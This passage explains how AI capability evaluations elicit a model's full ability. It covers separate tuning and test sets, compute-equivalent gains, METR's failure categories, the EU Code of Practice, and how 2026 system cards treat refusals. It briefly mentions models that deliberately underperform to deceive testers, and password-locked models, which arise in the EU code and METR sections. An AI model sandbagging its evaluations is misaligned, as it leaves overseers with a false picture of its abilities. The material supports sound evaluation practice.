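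The errors are rarely independent, because all the methods are tested on the same problems and an unusually hard set lowers every score. If the correlation between any two methods' errors is r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 5.8 points to 4.1. The inflation is also smaller when one method is clearly the best. If one of the five had a true solve rate of 60% and the others 50%, the highest score would average about 61%.

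The cure is to choose the method on one set of problems, called development items, and report its score on another. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so in the example with five equal methods the expected score returns to 50%. The International Network describes tuning on the reported items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets with no items in common:

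- two to five items for trying things out by hand
- typically 70 to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings
- the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, which the evaluator should not look at earlier

On a test with 100 problems, this leaves about 25 for the final score and doubles its standard error to 10 points. That is a large loss of precision for removing a bias of six points. According to the guidance, the number of items matters more than the percentages, so a large benchmark doesn't need to use most of its items for tuning. This is rarely a problem in planning, because a program can generate one batch of Blocksworld problems for tuning and a thousand new ones for the score.

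Aali and colleagues followed this rule only partly. Their optimisers compared candidate prompts on separate validation questions, but the final choice among the five methods was based on test scores. This should inflate the reported scores by less than two points on most of their benchmarks, which have 1,000 questions each, but the effect could be larger on the smallest, which has 308.

### Gains measured in training compute

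Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a planning test are hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed improvements in a common unit, the additional training compute that would have produced the same improvement. They used it for techniques that developers or users apply after the main training, including prompts, tools and outside programs.

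Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p without a technique and p* with it. If a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to reach p*, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique helps as much on that test as five times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from published scores rather than running experiments, and could often give only a lower bound. Toolformer, for instance, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain on those tests was more than 20.

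| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| A trained verifier that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Tree of thoughts | Not enough data | 100 times |

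They could not calculate a gain for tree of thoughts because the calculation needs scores from models with different amounts of training, and the original experiments had used mainly GPT-4. They wrote only that tree search does better on deduction problems with several possible solution paths.

These estimates date from 2023. A reasoning model already writes a chain of thought, so a prompt that asks for one can no longer add the same gain. Even then, Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, and they noted that chains of thought usually help larger models more, so the gain depends on the starting model. The ratio also leaves out the compute used to answer, so a technique with a large gain could still be a poor use of a fixed inference budget.

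The AI Security Institute gives a similar range, comparing the effect of elicitation to that of using five to twenty times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues report some figures far higher than twenty, and many of their figures are lower bounds. They suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, because someone may later find a cheap way to improve it.

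### Which failures count?

METR (2024), an organisation that tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own, has published guidelines for eliciting a model's full abilities. Testers first improve the prompts, tools and surrounding program on a development set. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in a chain of thought, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context. The testers then run the model on the test set, read the failures and sort them into three kinds.

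| Kind of failure | Example from METR | What testers do about it on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, continue from that point, or count a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept | Count a failure, after trying to fix such failures on the development set |
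| Tradeoff: a fix here may cause trouble elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and count what remains as failures |

Sorting failures this way can change what we conclude from a planning test. METR lists giving up with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure. Reasoning models cut their reasoning short on the Tower of Hanoi, so a tester following METR would have tried to make them continue before treating this as a sign of a limit in ability. The models' illegal moves look more like real failures.

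METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a sign of overfitting, and a total that falls after testers exclude or rerun some attempts as a sign of gaming. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model, like those in *The Elicitation Game*.

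When METR published these guidelines, it called them informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. It also acknowledges that the result can be too low if testers mistake a fixable failure for a real one, and too high if they mistake a real failure for a fixable one.

The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist for experiments on elicitation. Researchers should set a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent test data from leaking into development. They should report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

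It also points out that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. So a claim about "the most a model could do" needs to specify who is using the model. A score from a tree search with hundreds of calls per problem describes the threat from someone who can write and pay for such a search. The original tree search with GPT-4 cost $0.74 per Game of 24 puzzle, so the price would have excluded few people.

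### What the European code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to a similar idea. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code or by other means. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

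The code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, commits signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art. They must minimise the risk of underestimating a model and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. The code names prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools, outside programs and the amount of computation at test time as ways to do this. Signatories must at least match two things:

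- what relevant attackers could get out of the model
- the tools and programs with which people are expected to use it

An evaluation may therefore need two scores for one model, since a hospital's assistant and a criminal's agent use different prompting methods. The code also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods, and calls for enough compute for long runs and repeats. It does not specify a prompting method, which keeps the rule from going out of date but leaves room for argument about what counts as state of the art.

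The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the practices of eight developers with this requirement. The reported practices included flexible token limits in tests of hacking ability and best-of-five scores in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### Refusals in the system cards of 2026

Dangerous abilities are harder to test because a well-trained model refuses many of the tasks. Ordinary grading counts a refusal as a failure, although a refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

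Anthropic deals with this in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 by also testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. In a test of running a harmful influence campaign, the released model continued to refuse. The helpful-only version attempted the work but fell well short of the level needed to run a campaign by itself. That shortfall is much better evidence of inability than the refusals, although the helpful-only version is not quite the model that the public uses.

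In its September system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) used a different adjustment. It counted detected refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper bound. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary that quotes this part of the card, suggests that the few large improvements in one group of tests are artefacts of the adjustment.

An invented example shows how that could happen:

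| | Tasks solved | Tasks refused | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 60% |
| New model | 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% |

The bound rises by 15 points even though the new model solved fewer tasks. A bound of 75% is defensible for a safety decision, but it is misleading as a measure of progress unless the developer also publishes the number of refusals.

4o4 AI reports that, in its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treats the standard model's safety results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with additional computation running in parallel. This may be reasonable for refusal rates, but it is riskier for difficult planning tasks because the extra computation is supposed to improve the answers.

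### What a report of planning scores should state

The table below is a checklist for a planning evaluation, with entries from an invented test.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find the highest share of problems the model can solve for up to $1 each |
| Model | Exact version and date, provider, reasoning effort, temperature |
| Prompts | Full text of every prompt, including those for judging; six versions tried on 300 development problems |
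| Solved examples | Two, with plans but no reasoning, from the same problem generator; neither is in the test |
| Samples | Five plans per problem; a problem counts as solved if any plan is valid |
| Budget | At most 30,000 generated tokens per plan; average use, price and share of runs that hit the limit |
| Checker | VAL, after a program converts the answer to PDDL; the model gets no feedback from it |
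| Result and uncertainty | 412 of 1,000 solved; 95% confidence interval 38% to 44% |

The list should include the provider because companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, as the International Network points out. The Network adds that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, so one run is not an exact measurement. For a tree search, the budget entry should also separate calls used to propose steps from calls used to evaluate them.

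Evaluators should publish transcripts where they can. NIST, the US standards agency, cites the programming benchmark SWE-bench, whose public logs let outsiders check the effect of a loophole after it was discovered. In planning, transcripts would show whether a model chose a bad move or a good move was mistranslated into PDDL. Carro, Burnell and colleagues go further in *PREP-Eval*, proposing that evaluators register their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a method after seeing the scores.

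ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, advises against releasing test sets in full, because developers may train later models on them, and against publishing methods that would help attackers. A planning evaluator can publish a few sample problems and the generator's settings while keeping the test problems private.

The same guidance illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model's 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87% does not prove that the other model is better.

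Comparing separate intervals can also be too cautious when both methods are tested on the same problems. Suppose method A solves 50 of 100 problems and method B solves 62. Their intervals overlap, at about 40% to 60% and 52% to 71%. But if both methods solved 47 of the same problems, A alone solved three and B alone solved 15. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This comparison, known as McNemar's test, requires the result for each problem, so a report should include those results as well as the totals.
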